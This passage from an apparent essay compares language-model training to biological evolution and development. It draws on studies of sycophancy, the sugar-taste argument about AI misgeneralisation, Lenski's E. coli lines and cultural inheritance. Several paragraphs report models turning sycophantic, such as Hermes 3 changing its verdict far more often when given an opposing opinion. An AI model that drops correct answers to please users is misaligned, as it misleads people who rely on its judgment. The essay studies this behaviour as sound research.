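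But in those experiments the label depended only on which model had written the answer. The developers adopted that rule for reasons of quality, but gradient descent had no access to those reasons. It responded to every statistical difference between the two sets of answers that the network could pick up, whether or not the developers wanted it to.

Yang and colleagues show how researchers can use the data alone to draw a narrower distinction, between data that contain sycophancy and preferences that favour it. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training text activated it. They then subtracted each rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's. The preference favours sycophancy if the preferred answer scores 0.07 and the rejected one 0.05, but not if both score 0.06, even though the data still contain it.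 Preferred answers scored higher on average in all three families, though preference training often didn't make the models more sycophantic on the tests.

Treating an animal's evolution and development as one history also affects a common argument about AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares use people's taste for sugar to illustrate how a trained system can misbehave in new surroundings. Pope objects that nobody trained a brain in the ancestral environment and then moved it to the modern one. Each person's brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancestors and modern people are more like two training runs on different data. A language model, by contrast, goes from training into use with the same weights.

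The objection is stronger for what people learn to want than for what they inherit. Newborn babies already like sweet tastes, so part of the preference did pass from the old environment to the new one. The sugar example therefore raises at least two questions that a single training run doesn't separate: what the lineage passed on, and what each brain then learned from its surroundings. Mowshowitz also replies that Pope's view is not very comforting, because it makes an AI's values depend on the details of each training run, which developers keep changing.

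### One run is one history

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve came to grow faster on the sugar he fed them. Only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another chemical in the flasks, when oxygen was present, and that took more than 30,000 generations. Faster growth was close to inevitable under those conditions, while the use of citrate depended heavily on chance. Someone who had watched only the citrate-eating population would have seen each change happen once and could not have known which one depended on chance.

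Large pretraining runs are usually done only once. More checkpoints from that run would show the order of events in more detail, but not what would have happened in another run. Repeating the run helps, though a few repetitions leave a lot of doubt. A trait that appears by chance in half of all runs will still appear in all of three runs one time in eight, and in all of six one time in 64.

Itzhak and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning with three seeds and found that the seed changed the biases only a little. This is useful evidence about fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how much the biases would vary if OLMo's pretraining began again from different random weights. Small models trained with different seeds have gone through much the same stages, but some of their traits may still differ.

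In the peanut case, the chance that Hermes 3 would change its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given an opposing opinion, while the chance for Meta's own chat model rose only from 49% to 60%. Both began as the same pretrained Llama model, but their developers used different data and methods, so the recipes may have caused the difference. Hermes 3 might also have reacted differently if its developers had repeated their recipe with a new seed. Huang and Cai acknowledge that their margins of error cover variation between test items and not between independent runs.

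Some inferences don't need a second run. An auditor who wants to know which questions make a particular released model back down needs that model's own history. For the Tülu 3 model with 70 billion weights, the preference-training checkpoint identified the most sensitive fifth of the questions with 90% precision, compared with 50% for a model that had taken another route from the same start. But a researcher needs more than one run to go from "this model acquired the trait at this stage" to "models trained this way acquire the trait at this stage".

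### Is the line any clearer in biology?

A defender of using one run for both histories could reply that the line biologists draw between development and evolution has become less clear. Mayr thought we learn nothing about how selection built a genetic program by explaining how that program builds an animal. Kevin Laland and colleagues questioned this division in 2011, arguing that causes often run in both directions, which they call reciprocal causation. Evolution shapes how an animal develops, and what the animal then does can change the course of evolution.

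The peacock's tail is a standard example. Peahens choose males with impressive tails, so a peahen's behaviour, which Mayr would class as a proximate cause, also creates selection on the tail. Her preference evolves in turn, because her choice affects what her offspring inherit. Similarly, a beaver dam changes the conditions in which later generations live, so it can change which beavers leave the most young.

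Other biologists defend Mayr's separation and think its critics confuse how a trait works with why it evolved. The critics mostly accept that the two questions differ, but object to leaving development out of the evolutionary answer. Patrick Bateson and Laland took a similar position in their 2013 review of Tinbergen's four questions, fifty years after he proposed them. They kept the questions but argued that the answer to one can help answer another.

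Reciprocal causation makes up for little of what a single run lacks. It requires two processes that affect each other, as a peahen's choice of mate and the inheritance of peacocks' tails do. Biologists who accept it can still isolate a chick, let another species raise it, or count the members of a population. In a pretraining run, the weights affect the next update, which then changes the weights, but this feedback occurs within one process.

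Cultural inheritance is a better reply. People inherit languages, recipes and tools by learning them, so culture already combines acquiring a trait with passing it on. Language models also get their text from culture. Writers copied and altered one another's phrases for centuries, and some ways of writing lasted while others disappeared. A model that says "Great question!" before correcting someone may have picked up a polite habit with a long history. That history is separate from the training run, and historians can study it without examining the model.

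This restores some of the distinction between what a trait is for and how it was learned. The model learned its polite phrase from text, but the phrase had spread among people because it made disagreement easier. The same now applies to text written by models. Yang and colleagues point out that larger models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples in their study. Some of the sycophancy a small model shows before preference training may therefore come from another model's preference training. The team couldn't check this because the larger models' makers keep their training recipes private.

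Culture also passes limited information from one generation to the next. A child who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words. At roughly 6 bits a word, allowing for how predictable language is, that is a little under a billion bits, less than the genome's capacity. Children also learn by watching and doing, so the true figure is higher, but they still have to rebuild what their parents know from what they see and hear. Pretraining on text is a similar process on a vastly larger scale. No child receives a copy of a parent's brain, so copying a checkpoint has no counterpart in human culture.

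Culture also makes it hard to separate inherited from learned behaviour in a model. Adoption can separate them in people, since a child adopted as a baby grows up speaking the adoptive family's language, whatever the birth parents spoke. But a model gets most of what it learns from the cultural record, and removing the whole record would leave no behaviour to compare. Researchers can train on different parts of the record, but they can't find out what language models would be like if people had developed other habits of writing. Changing the random seed changes the starting weights and the order of the texts, but every run still learns from the same written history.
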